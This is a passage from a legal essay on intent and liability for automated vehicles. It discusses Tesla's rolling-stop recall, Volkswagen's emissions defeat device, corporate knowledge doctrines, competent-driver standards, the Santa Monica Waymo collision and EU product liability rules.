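NHTSA officials met Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and the next day Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. It disabled the function with another update. Tesla wrote on the recall form that the function was "designed to allow" the car through without a full stop, so the officials did not have to infer the design from the car's behaviour. Such an admission leaves little to dispute, but it was easy to obtain because the function had a name, a setting and a written list of conditions.

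The list also shows how the car would have behaved in other circumstances, which an investigator would otherwise have to test. The car stops if a pedestrian is present, which rules out an aim of hitting people and leaves a choice to break a traffic rule when the road seemed clear. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the function on similar grounds, writing that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and went on only with a clear view. His defense is about risk, and it concedes that the choice was deliberate.

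Whether the choice was also reckless would depend on what Tesla knew about how well the car could detect its surroundings, since two of the conditions concern what the car detected, not what was there. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. The driver also chose to leave the setting on, and under a status test he would still get the ticket.

Oblique intent is hard to apply to a large fleet. Suppose that one rolling stop in ten million injures somebody and that each of the 53,822 cars makes ten a day. Each driver takes a negligible risk, but the fleet injures a person about every 19 days, and the company can be virtually certain of several injuries within a year. If that certainty were enough to prove intent, the makers of ordinary cars would intend thousands of deaths, because they also know that some of their cars will kill. Courts are unlikely to go that far.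 A better test is whether the benefit justified the risk, as in the law of recklessness. The benefit of a rolling stop is small, because it saves only a few seconds at a junction.

### Unlawful driving without a named function

In February 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same beta software. Fortune (2023) reports that the cars could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely and disregard speed limits. Tesla had agreed a year earlier to disable the rolling stop. Without a named function to explain them, the incomplete stops in the new recall might have been a design choice, a behavior the software had learned or a failure to detect the sign.

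The same uncertainty has come up in a larger investigation. In October 2025 NHTSA began examining about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with the software engaged, such as running red lights and driving against traffic. Fourteen of the reports involved a crash or fire, and 23 people were hurt. That December the agency told Tesla, in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), that it would assess the software's ability to detect signals, signs and lane markings accurately and respond appropriately. It later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer one of its questions (NHTSA (2026)).

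That question is about competence, not about whether Tesla chose the violations, though the answer could lead the agency to ask about choice as well. If the logs show that a car never registered a red light, the fault is in its perception. If they show that the car registered the light and went anyway, the agency can ask who set that response and why.

### From code to people at Volkswagen

Investigators of Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which did not involve steering or braking, traced a hidden choice from the software to named managers. In official emissions tests, a car runs on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected this schedule and kept the pollution controls fully working only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

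Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), worked out how the software recognised a test. They studied the program inside the engine's control unit, together with technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts had been trading online. The documents called the relevant function the "acoustic condition", which suggests something to do with engine noise. It worked as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software assumed that a test might be under way, provided that the temperatures and air pressure were within very wide limits.
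2. It then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. For each test schedule it stored an upper and a lower curve, and a car following that schedule would stay between them.
3. Once the car had strayed outside every pair of curves, the software ruled out a test and switched to its dirtier road settings.

By December 2014 some versions had a further check on certain schedules. If the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for a second, the check could rule out that the car was being tested, since a car on rollers does not turn corners.

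Contag and colleagues also wrote a program to look for pairs of curves automatically. It successfully analysed 924 versions of the software in an average of less than two minutes each and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. At least one test schedule was active in 333 of those. They confirmed in 247 versions that the result changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas, one of the main ways of reducing nitrogen oxides.

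The code was strong evidence that somebody had planned to cheat, since it is hard to think of an honest reason for an engine to store the timetable of a government test. It was weaker evidence of who had planned it, because Bosch, the supplier, had written the software and Volkswagen had adjusted its numerical settings. Contag and colleagues concluded that Bosch created the device and Volkswagen enabled it, but they could not have learned from the code which managers approved it or what those managers had been told.

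Documents and witnesses supplied the evidence of intent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, from January 2017, quotes a May 2006 email in which an engineer warned colleagues that the acoustic function was "pure" cycle-beating and must not go into the American cars in that form. That autumn, other engineers objected to the head of engine development, who told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught. His successor approved the project again after a heated meeting in October 2007.

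The reason for the steering check is also documented. In 2012 parts began failing in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. When the engineers explained this to two supervisors, the supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used in the explanation. One of the supervisors authorised the steering check in April 2013 so that the software would recognise tests more reliably.

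In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California's regulator that the cars behaved differently on the rollers. Other employees then deleted files, many of which the company later recovered. Volkswagen also interviewed hundreds of witnesses for the prosecutors. James Liang, an engineer, admitted in his own plea that he had helped design the software to cheat the tests (U.S. Department of Justice).

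The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* names six more executives and employees whom a grand jury had indicted. According to prosecutors, Jens Hadler was the manager who presided over the 2007 meeting. In May 2025 a German court convicted him and three other former managers over the scandal and sentenced him to four and a half years in prison (Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025)).

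### What can replace the line of code

Contag and colleagues could find Volkswagen's rule because somebody had written it into the code. In a learned driving system, the equivalent may be spread across millions of numbers that no engineer chose. Suppose a company trains a network on recordings of human drivers, many of whom roll past stop signs, and the network learns to do the same. Investigators who searched the code for a stop-sign rule would find nothing, so they would have to examine the company's decisions about the network.

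One of those decisions is the reward function, the formula that scores the network's actions if the company also trains it by trial and error. If the formula deducts points for delay but none for failing to stop, someone wrote it that way, usually on a date that can be established. But this proves a choice to break the law only if that person understood what the formula would lead the vehicle to do. The selection of recordings may reveal more, since an engineer who removes every clip of a driver running a red light but keeps the rolling stops has evidently thought about both.

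Test results are better evidence of knowledge. If a report shows that the car failed to stop in 300 of 1,000 simulated approaches, everyone who read it knew what the car did, whatever the cause. A manager who then approves the release makes much the same decision as Tesla did in 2020, although nobody programmed the car to roll through stops. A company that never ran such a test may only have been negligent, unless somebody avoided the test for fear of the result. US courts can treat such deliberate blindness as knowledge, as the Supreme Court explained in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011).

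Investigators can also test the finished vehicle. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the road tests that exposed Volkswagen, has since published a seven-step method for finding suspicious emissions settings by testing a car instead of reading its code (ICCT's *VW defeat devices*). Investigators could test a driving system in a similar way, by running counterfactual scenarios like soid's with the actual car on a test track.

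The results would need more careful interpretation than Volkswagen's did. If hand-written software made a car stop fully only when a police car was in view, that would be strong evidence that the company intended it. But human drivers do the same, and a network trained on recordings of their driving could pick up the habit without anyone at the company wanting it or noticing.

### How a company comes to know something

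A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes to it the intent of its people. In the United States, almost any employee's intent can count. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Volkswagen admitted responsibility in nearly those words in its plea agreement. The supervisors in the agreement all ranked below the management board, so the company could plead guilty without admitting that any board member knew.

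English courts traditionally looked for a company's intent only in people senior enough to be its "directing mind". In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971), a shop had charged full price for washing powder that Tesco was advertising at a discount. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager, who should have noticed, was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's. In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for fraud and other economic crimes, so that a company now commits such a crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within his authority. Volkswagen's head of engine development might well have been too junior for the old rule but senior enough for the new one.

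Neither approach works easily when the knowledge is divided among employees. For example, one team might know that a car's cameras work poorly at dusk, while another knows that the next update will rely on the cameras alone. Nobody would see the danger because nobody would know both facts.

Some American courts have combined what different employees knew to decide what their company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing up its knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to combine employees' knowledge in this way to establish that a contractor had knowingly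 made false claims to the government.

The doctrine is easier to defend for facts than for intentions, because partial knowledge of a fact can be combined into full knowledge, but combining innocent purposes doesn't produce a guilty one. In the dusk example, the main complaint is that the company failed to bring the teams together, which sounds more like negligence than knowledge.

### Punitive damages

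In American civil cases, the company's state of mind can also affect how much it pays. Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but a defective product alone does not justify them. In California, the victim must prove oppression, fraud or malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil one and the criminal one. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the victim need not prove that anyone wanted to hurt him. Florida law, which governed the punitive award against Tesla in the 2025 Benavides case, requires equally strong evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

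Both states also limit whose conduct counts. In California, an officer, director or managing agent of the company must have acted with malice or have authorised or ratified the conduct. Florida accepts proof that officers, directors or managers knowingly condoned the conduct, or that the company's own gross negligence contributed to the harm.

The case of Ford's Pinto, a small car with a vulnerable fuel tank, shows how test results and a release decision can meet such a threshold. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy severely burned when another car hit a Pinto from behind. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness, and there was evidence that senior managers went ahead with the car even though fixing the design would have been cheap. The award did not require proof that Ford wanted to injure its customers.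 In 1980, an Indiana jury had acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over three other deaths in a Pinto, on different evidence and under the stricter criminal standard.

### Misleading the regulator in Britain

Britain's scheme focuses on what a company tells the government about safety. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company responsible for automated vehicles commits an offence if it gives false or misleading information that bears on their safety, or fails to provide such information when required. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. To avoid conviction, the company must prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. These offences seem to be aimed at conduct like Cruise's incomplete disclosure to American regulators after a 2023 robotaxi crash.

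Destroying, altering or suppressing required information is a separate offence, and it does require intent to prevent the regulator from receiving accurate information. In either case, the maximum sentence for an individual is five years in prison.

The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Suppose a company withholds tests showing that its cars miss cyclists at dusk, and one then kills a cyclist at dusk. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, prosecutors would have to show that the withheld tests would have shown a higher risk of that kind of dangerous incident. They would not have to prove that the regulator would have acted on them. The company has a defence if it proves that, by the time of the crash, its offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk.

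The Act also lets the regulator require a company to nominate an individual to answer for its safety information. If the information is false, that individual is guilty too unless he proves he was diligent, even if the company could have avoided guilt by proving its own diligence. A senior manager who consents to the offence or connives in it is also guilty.

These rules make it harder for each department to blame another. They could also create a new "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, if a company nominates somebody who has the title but no power to check what the engineers send. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does at least require the individual's consent. According to its official text, the offences were not yet in force in June 2026.

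### When no employee has a guilty mind

Critics of the company-intent view say it will fail most often in the cases where it is most needed. Volkswagen's fraud required people to know what they were doing. A fatal mistake by machine-learning software may result from the work of hundreds of people who competently labelled images, adjusted rewards and ran simulations. There may be no incriminating email because nobody did anything wrong.

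A company's size does not prove this objection. Investigators found the meeting at which one Volkswagen supervisor, who was in charge of about 10,000 employees, learned of the defeat device. But the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis argues that the gap will grow. American law defines a company's mental state through those of its employees (Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*), so a company that replaces employees with algorithms also removes the people whose mental states could make it guilty. Diamantis warned in Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that automation would increasingly make companies immune from most civil and criminal liability.

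Diamantis's remedy, in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, is to treat the algorithms on which a company relies as part of the corporate mind. The proposal applies the "extended mind" thesis from philosophy, which holds that a person's mind includes any outside aid that sufficiently assists thought, such as a calculator or a card index. In *The Body Corporate*, Diamantis (2021) addresses the related question of which parts of a company can act unlawfully on its behalf.

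This view is appealing for automated vehicles. If a taxi firm's human driver sees a cyclist and drives into her anyway, American law can attribute what he knew to the firm. It seems odd that the firm should be better off for replacing him with software that detected the same cyclist and also drove into her, since the firm chose the software and keeps the fares.

The difficulty is deciding what the software "knew". Uber's system in Tempe never classed Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so lawyers could argue at length about what Uber would have known on this theory. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge that auditors could calculate and courts could review. Such measures might show that information was available in a company's systems and influenced a decision. They would not show that anyone understood the danger and went ahead, which is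 what a conviction for knowing wrongdoing is normally supposed to mean.

Treating the software's data as the company's knowledge could also blur the difference between Volkswagen, whose managers planned a deception, and a company that made an honest mistake. The case for treating the data this way is stronger for compensation or a recall than for a criminal conviction.

Britain's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* is another way to deal with scattered responsibility. A company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and grossly breaches its duty of care, and senior management's part was a substantial element of that breach. The prosecution need not show that any one manager was guilty, so in the dusk example it could rely on the failure to bring the two teams together. A company whose managers tested carefully and still missed the fault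 would not be guilty, and it is hard to see what convicting it would achieve.

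## The view that liability should not depend on intent

Under the fifth approach, an injured person's claim does not depend on what anyone wanted or knew. A company whose managers tested carefully and still missed a fault may have committed no crime, but a cyclist hit by its car is hurt just as badly as if the managers had been reckless. A court either measures the vehicle's driving or design against an outside standard or makes the company pay whether or not the vehicle met one.

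In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the American lawyer Yavar Bathaee described the problem with tests of intent, which assume that somebody chose the conduct and could, in principle, explain why. A developer who trains a network to shorten journeys may be unable to predict that the vehicle will push into a small gap, or to explain why it did. An investigator can prove what goal the developer set, but that goal is poor evidence that the developer intended the manoeuvre.

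Causation can also fail because courts often limit liability to harm that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen. If nobody could predict the manoeuvre, the developer can argue that the harm was unforeseeable, even though the software plainly produced it, and this argument becomes stronger the less anyone understands the system.

Bathaee proposed a sliding scale. Courts would keep the ordinary tests, including intent, where people supervise a program closely or can see how it reaches its decisions, and relax them as the program becomes more autonomous and opaque. He opposed a general rule of strict liability.

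Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, assume in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that a program has no intentions of its own. They treat it as an agent that creates risks for other people while working for a human principal. Courts already apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to people whose thoughts they cannot prove. Ayres and Balkin would apply these standards to the companies that design and use the programs, so that a company does not owe the public less care when it replaces an employee with software.

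Diamantis has the same worry about companies that automate, but he would count the software as part of the company's mind. Ayres and Balkin's approach instead requires a standard of good driving, or of good design, that a court can apply. The court then does not need to establish a state of mind or look for functional intent in the vehicle's decisions.

### The careful and competent driver

The most familiar standard is the conduct of a good human driver. The United Nations' Regulation No. 157 on lane-keeping systems combines this comparison with fixed limits. An earlier text of the regulation, which Lexploria reproduces, sets following distances, such as 26.7 metres (1.6 seconds of travel) at 60 km/h. Where no specific rule applies, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

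An annex to the regulation gives two mathematical models of this driver. One, based largely on Japanese research, covers situations where another vehicle cuts in ahead.

| What the model driver does | Value |
|---|---|
| Perceives a risk | When the other vehicle is more than 0.375 m off the centre of its lane |
| Assesses the risk | 0.4 s |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 s later |
| Reaches full braking | 0.6 s after that |
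| Brakes at most | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |

Suppose a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second cuts in front of a car travelling at 30. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the model driver brakes, by 5.5 metres while the braking builds, and by another 3.9 metres before the two speeds match. If the lorry was more than 21 metres ahead when the risk became perceptible, the model driver avoids it, so an automated car that hits it has done worse than the standard. If the lorry was 15 metres ahead, the model driver crashes too, so the collision is not evidence that the automated car failed.

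Anyone can repeat this calculation, unlike an expert's judgement of what a good driver would have done. But real drivers are less uniform than the modelled one. Some notice a drifting lorry sooner, and some ease off before there is any emergency. In the annex's second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, the vehicle brakes gradually as the risk grows.

The result can depend on which model of a careful driver is used. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a program that steers a simulated vehicle into conflict with an automated car, looking for collisions that a careful driver would have avoided. In city traffic, the Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions the program produced, the Japanese model 79.7%, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety 97.1%.

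All three model drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the automated car was at fault depended on which model driver the analyst picked. These figures do not estimate how many real crashes are avoidable, because the program searched for avoidable ones. A defence lawyer could still use the disagreement between the models, especially after a crash at a roundabout, where the share of collisions the Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided fell to 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues point out that a model driver who can only brake has fewer ways to escape a conflict from the side.

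The standard now applies to much more than motorway lane-keeping. UN News (2026) reports that rules the United Nations announced in June 2026 require an automated driving system to match or exceed a competent human driver. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules cover levels 3 to 5 and exclude systems that keep learning and modifying themselves while in use. That exclusion should help investigators, since the software they test is more likely to be the software that was running during the crash. The rules are not binding in Canada, for example, until the government adopts them in domestic regulations.

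"At least as safe as a careful driver" can mean as safe on average or as safe in every encounter. A fleet that halves the number of deaths meets the standard on average, yet one of its cars may hit a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have avoided. A regulator deciding whether to license the fleet has good reason to look mainly at the average, but the pedestrian's claim concerns a single encounter.

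### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had climbed out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and hurried into the road between that car and the tall Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the robotaxi's approach speed as 17 mph. The robotaxi braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

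Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also says that, according to Waymo's own "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. On those figures, the human driver's car would have hit her with more than five times the energy.

The NTSB account gives no impact speed, and Waymo's statement omits the girl's distance when she came into view and the hypothetical human driver's reaction time. If she appeared 12 metres ahead, for example, the values in Regulation 157 would give some idea of how much these details matter, although they were meant for motorways.

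| Model driver | Approach speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reaction (1.15 s) | 17 mph | Hits her at about 14 mph |
| Reacts 0.3 s sooner | 17 mph | Hits her at about 6 mph |
| Standard reaction | 15 mph | Hits her at about 7 mph |
| Standard reaction | 14 mph | Stops half a metre short |

Waymo's comparison appears to give the human driver the same approach speed as its car, so it tests reaction time, where the software should do better. But a careful driver passing a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time might already have slowed down, and in this example driving 3 mph slower helps more than reacting very quickly.

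The speed limit doesn't determine what speed was careful. The girl was in a 25 mph zone, so 17 mph was lawful there, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. The robotaxi had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. The NTSB has not published the robotaxi's speed in the 15 mph zone.

Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people driving through school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. He is probably right about many drivers, but the United Nations rules call for a comparison with a careful driver.

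NHTSA's inquiry covers more than braking. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation five days after the collision, the agency asks whether the car used "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and it plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools. The agency has also asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, and why the system made the decisions that led to the collision. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

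Neither agency had announced a conclusion by 9 November 2026, when *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentioned the investigation. The report was about a separate problem, Waymo cars passing school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025 to fix this, but most of the incidents NHTSA was now examining had happened after the company said the remedy was in place. Waymo said it had received no citations of this kind since March. NHTSA can decide whether the remedy worked without finding out what anyone at Waymo intended.

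### A duty of care for the computer driver

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in vehicle safety, would bring the human comparison into ordinary negligence law. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that the law recognise a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human one. A court would proceed as follows:

1. Establish that the computer driver was in charge of the vehicle at the time.
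2. Ask whether a competent and attentive human driver, in the same place, would have driven differently.
3. If so, treat the computer driver as negligent, whatever happened inside the software.
4. Check that this conduct caused the injury, as in any other negligence claim.
5. Make the manufacturer pay, since the computer driver has no money.

If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist, her lawyer can show the jury a video and does not have to find the faulty code or pay an expert to look for it. The company cannot defend itself by arguing that its fleet is safer on average than human drivers, just as a person with thirty years of safe driving is still negligent when he runs a red light.

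Widen and Koopman suggest that when a car prompts its driver to take over, the computer driver should stay responsible for at least ten seconds, and longer if the person reasonably needs more time. This would protect a driver whose car hands over control just before a crash, but it would do little for a driver using assistance that never issues such a prompt.

The standard gives no clear answer in the Santa Monica case. The girl's lawyer would argue that a competent driver slows down beside a line of cars at a school, and Waymo's lawyer would argue that a competent driver already going 17 mph would have hit her harder. Neither argument depends on anyone's state of mind, but a jury would have to decide at which moment to compare the car with a competent driver, much as juries have done when judging human drivers' earlier choices.

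Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Computational Foreseeability* that an automated car should not be held to the standard of a human driver. The car may predict events in a high-speed manoeuvre better than a person can, which would make the human standard too low. But it may fail to understand a cyclist who is trying to catch the driver's eye, and in that case the standard may be too high. They would instead compare the car with a reasonable automated vehicle, using a library of scenarios that one expert builds and another checks.

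The foreseeability test uses a formula that American lawyers associate with the judge Learned Hand. A precaution is worth taking if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. In the main example, a ball rolls into a quiet residential street and a child runs after it. The car's plan has a cost of 9,000 units, while slowing and stopping would cost 37,000, so the burden of the precaution is 28,000. The expected loss from driving on is far higher, at 1,162,965, so the harm counts as foreseeable.

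On a busy highway, stopping suddenly could cause a serious collision from behind, which raises the burden to 1,878,000. Because this exceeds the expected loss of 868,190, Kraus and colleagues class the harm as unforeseeable. That label is misleading because they value a death at 1,869,000, slightly less than the burden, so the child's death would count as unforeseeable even if it were certain. The formula measures whether a precaution was worthwhile, and courts normally use it to decide whether someone took reasonable care.

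It is more helpful when read that way. In the quiet street, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of killing the child is above about 1.5%. Both sides in a trial could then argue about that percentage and about the costs. However, the costs are Kraus and colleagues' own illustrations, and a company choosing its own figures would have an interest in the result.

### Defective design

A claimant may also accept that the car worked as designed and argue that the design was defective. American courts use two main tests for this, and California accepts either. Both come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an industrial loader that tipped over.

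Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most people expect a robotaxi not to drive into a stationary fire engine, but they have no settled expectation of how soon its laser sensor should recognise a child behind a large SUV. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court confined the test to failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience, so many disputes about driving software will fall outside it.

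Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what new problems it would have brought. In California, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Many other states follow the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, a summary of the law that courts often adopt, under which the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design.

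For Santa Monica, an alternative might be to cap the speed at 12 mph beside a queue of cars near a school. Over 100 metres, that would add between five and six seconds to a passenger's trip compared with driving at 17 mph. The delay is small, but Waymo could reply that the car cannot always recognise such a queue, or that impatient drivers would overtake it and create a worse danger for children.

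The best evidence of a feasible alternative is often the next software release, such as Uber's revised program after the Tempe crash. Federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove a defect, because companies might then hesitate to make repairs. California's state courts do allow it in strict-liability cases, so whether a claimant can use the update could depend on which court hears the case.

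### Inference from the accident itself

Sometimes a claimant can't say what was wrong with the car, only that it did something no sound car does. An English court faced a similar problem in *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not explain how it fell, but the judges held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

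The usual American version of res ipsa loquitur has three conditions. The accident must be of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, the defendant must have had exclusive control of the thing that caused it, and the claimant must not have caused it. A jury may then infer negligence, though in most states it doesn't have to.

The malfunction doctrine uses similar reasoning to prove a defect rather than carelessness. In the Restatement's version, the accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and must not have been caused solely by something else, such as poor maintenance or a driver's mistake. The claimant does not have to identify the specific defect. Some drivers in the litigation over Toyota's unintended acceleration relied on this kind of inference.

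Automated vehicles differ from one another most in whether the operator has exclusive control. If a robotaxi swerves into a parked van on a dry, empty street, few explanations lie outside the company's control, because the company owns the car, cleans its sensors, writes the software and decides when to update it. A private owner may have missed a service or replaced a windscreen in front of a camera. With driver assistance, a person is also at the controls, and the Katy manufacturer's answer, that the driver pressed the accelerator, is the kind of alternative cause that defeats the inference.

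Courts do not always require the defendant to have controlled the product at the moment of the accident. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand after it had left the bottler. The California Supreme Court let her rely on *res ipsa loquitur* because the bottler had control when the negligence probably occurred and she had shown that nobody mishandled the bottle afterward. A private owner of an automated vehicle could similarly argue that the manufacturer controlled the software throughout, if he can rule out his own modifications and damage to the sensors.

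None of this would help the girl in Santa Monica much. Careful drivers in cars without defects sometimes hit children who run out from behind other vehicles, so the collision alone is weak evidence of negligence or a defect.

### The European directive on defective products

The European Union has put a version of these inferences into law. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly treats software as a product. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but two of the directive's articles make this easier.

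Suppose a robotaxi swerves across a cycle lane and breaks a woman's leg. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so raw sensor data may not be enough.

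Under Article 10, the court presumes that the car was defective in any of these circumstances:

- The manufacturer has failed to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The claimant shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

The court also presumes causation if the car is defective and the injury is typical of that defect. If a defect, a causal link or both remain excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, especially because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that what she cannot prove is likely. The court then presumes it.

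The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. In the cycle-lane example, it might prove that the car swerved to avoid a falling branch and that a careful driver would have done the same. This makes the company that wrote the software responsible for explaining it, which seems better than asking the injured woman to do so. The developer of Bathaee's opaque system would no longer gain an advantage from its opacity alone.

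The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has none of the new disclosure duties or presumptions. Two robotaxis with identical software could therefore fall under different laws if they entered service a week apart. A major update may bring an older vehicle under the new rules, since the new directive's recitals treat a substantially modified product as new from the date of the modification. Parties will no doubt litigate whether a routine improvement to driving software is "substantial".

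Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. Until a country adopts the directive, claimants there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a presumption that the national statute excludes.

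### How judges treat automated vehicles

People can apply even an objective standard unevenly. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether judges would assess the same accident differently if software had been driving. They recruited 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at training conferences in the United States and Canada, and gave them short written cases. In each, a taxi hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building had blinded either the driver or the car's sensors. The judges read that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

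In the first experiment, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. The 531 judges divided the fault between her and the taxi, assigning an average of 52% to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. These averages fall on either side of 50%, which matters because in the states concerned a claimant who is mostly to blame recovers nothing. Among judges given the self-driving version, 67% put at least half the fault on the taxi, compared with 51% of those given the human-driven version.

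Judges also treated a human driver harshly. Among the human drivers who were given names, "Bonnie" received 47% of the fault and "Brad" received 39%. Bonnie's share was statistically indistinguishable from the self-driving taxi's.

In the second experiment, the taxi company had accepted full liability, so the 436 judges had to decide only what the pedestrian should receive for pain and suffering. About a fifth gave no answer. Among the rest, the average award for identical injuries was $330,000 when the taxi was self-driving and $256,000 when a human was driving.

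A few large awards raise those averages, and the median was $100,000 in both versions. The clearest difference was in the share of judges who awarded nothing, which was 6% in the self-driving case and 13% in the human one. An analysis designed for skewed data still found a significant effect. The effect was much larger among judges who identified as Republicans, whose average award rose from $172,000 in the human case to $365,000 in the self-driving one, than among Democrats, whose average rose from $409,000 to $430,000.

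Rachlinski and Wistrich interpret both results as bias. The second is hard to explain otherwise, since an injury is no worse when software causes it. They concede that the first has a more defensible explanation. Judges may expect machines to avoid accidents that people cannot, or may consider a driver's momentary lapse less blameworthy than a team of engineers' poor testing. A judge who follows Kraus's idea of a reasonable automated vehicle might defend the 52% on principle.

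The experiments lasted minutes and had no witnesses, lawyers or engineers, so the gap could shrink in a real trial. It may also shrink as robotaxis become ordinary. The result does not extend to shared driving, where Awad and colleagues found that people blame the human more when both make mistakes. A supervisor like Vasquez might therefore have reason to fear that a judge will be too quick to blame the human, while a company like Waymo might fear that a judge will be too quick to blame the car.

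Rachlinski and Wistrich see the same attitude in Germany's decision to double the maximum compensation under its strict-liability rules when an automated system was driving. Another possible explanation is that the victim of an ordinary car can also sue a careless driver for an unlimited sum, but there may be no careless driver to sue when the car was driving itself.

### Deliberate harm and punishment

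One objection to all these standards is that they treat a company that chose to endanger people like one that made an honest mistake. Most people think there is a moral difference between the two, and Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked. If one carmaker programs its cars to roll past stop signs and another fails to notice that its cars do so, a test that compares the car with a careful driver treats both companies the same.

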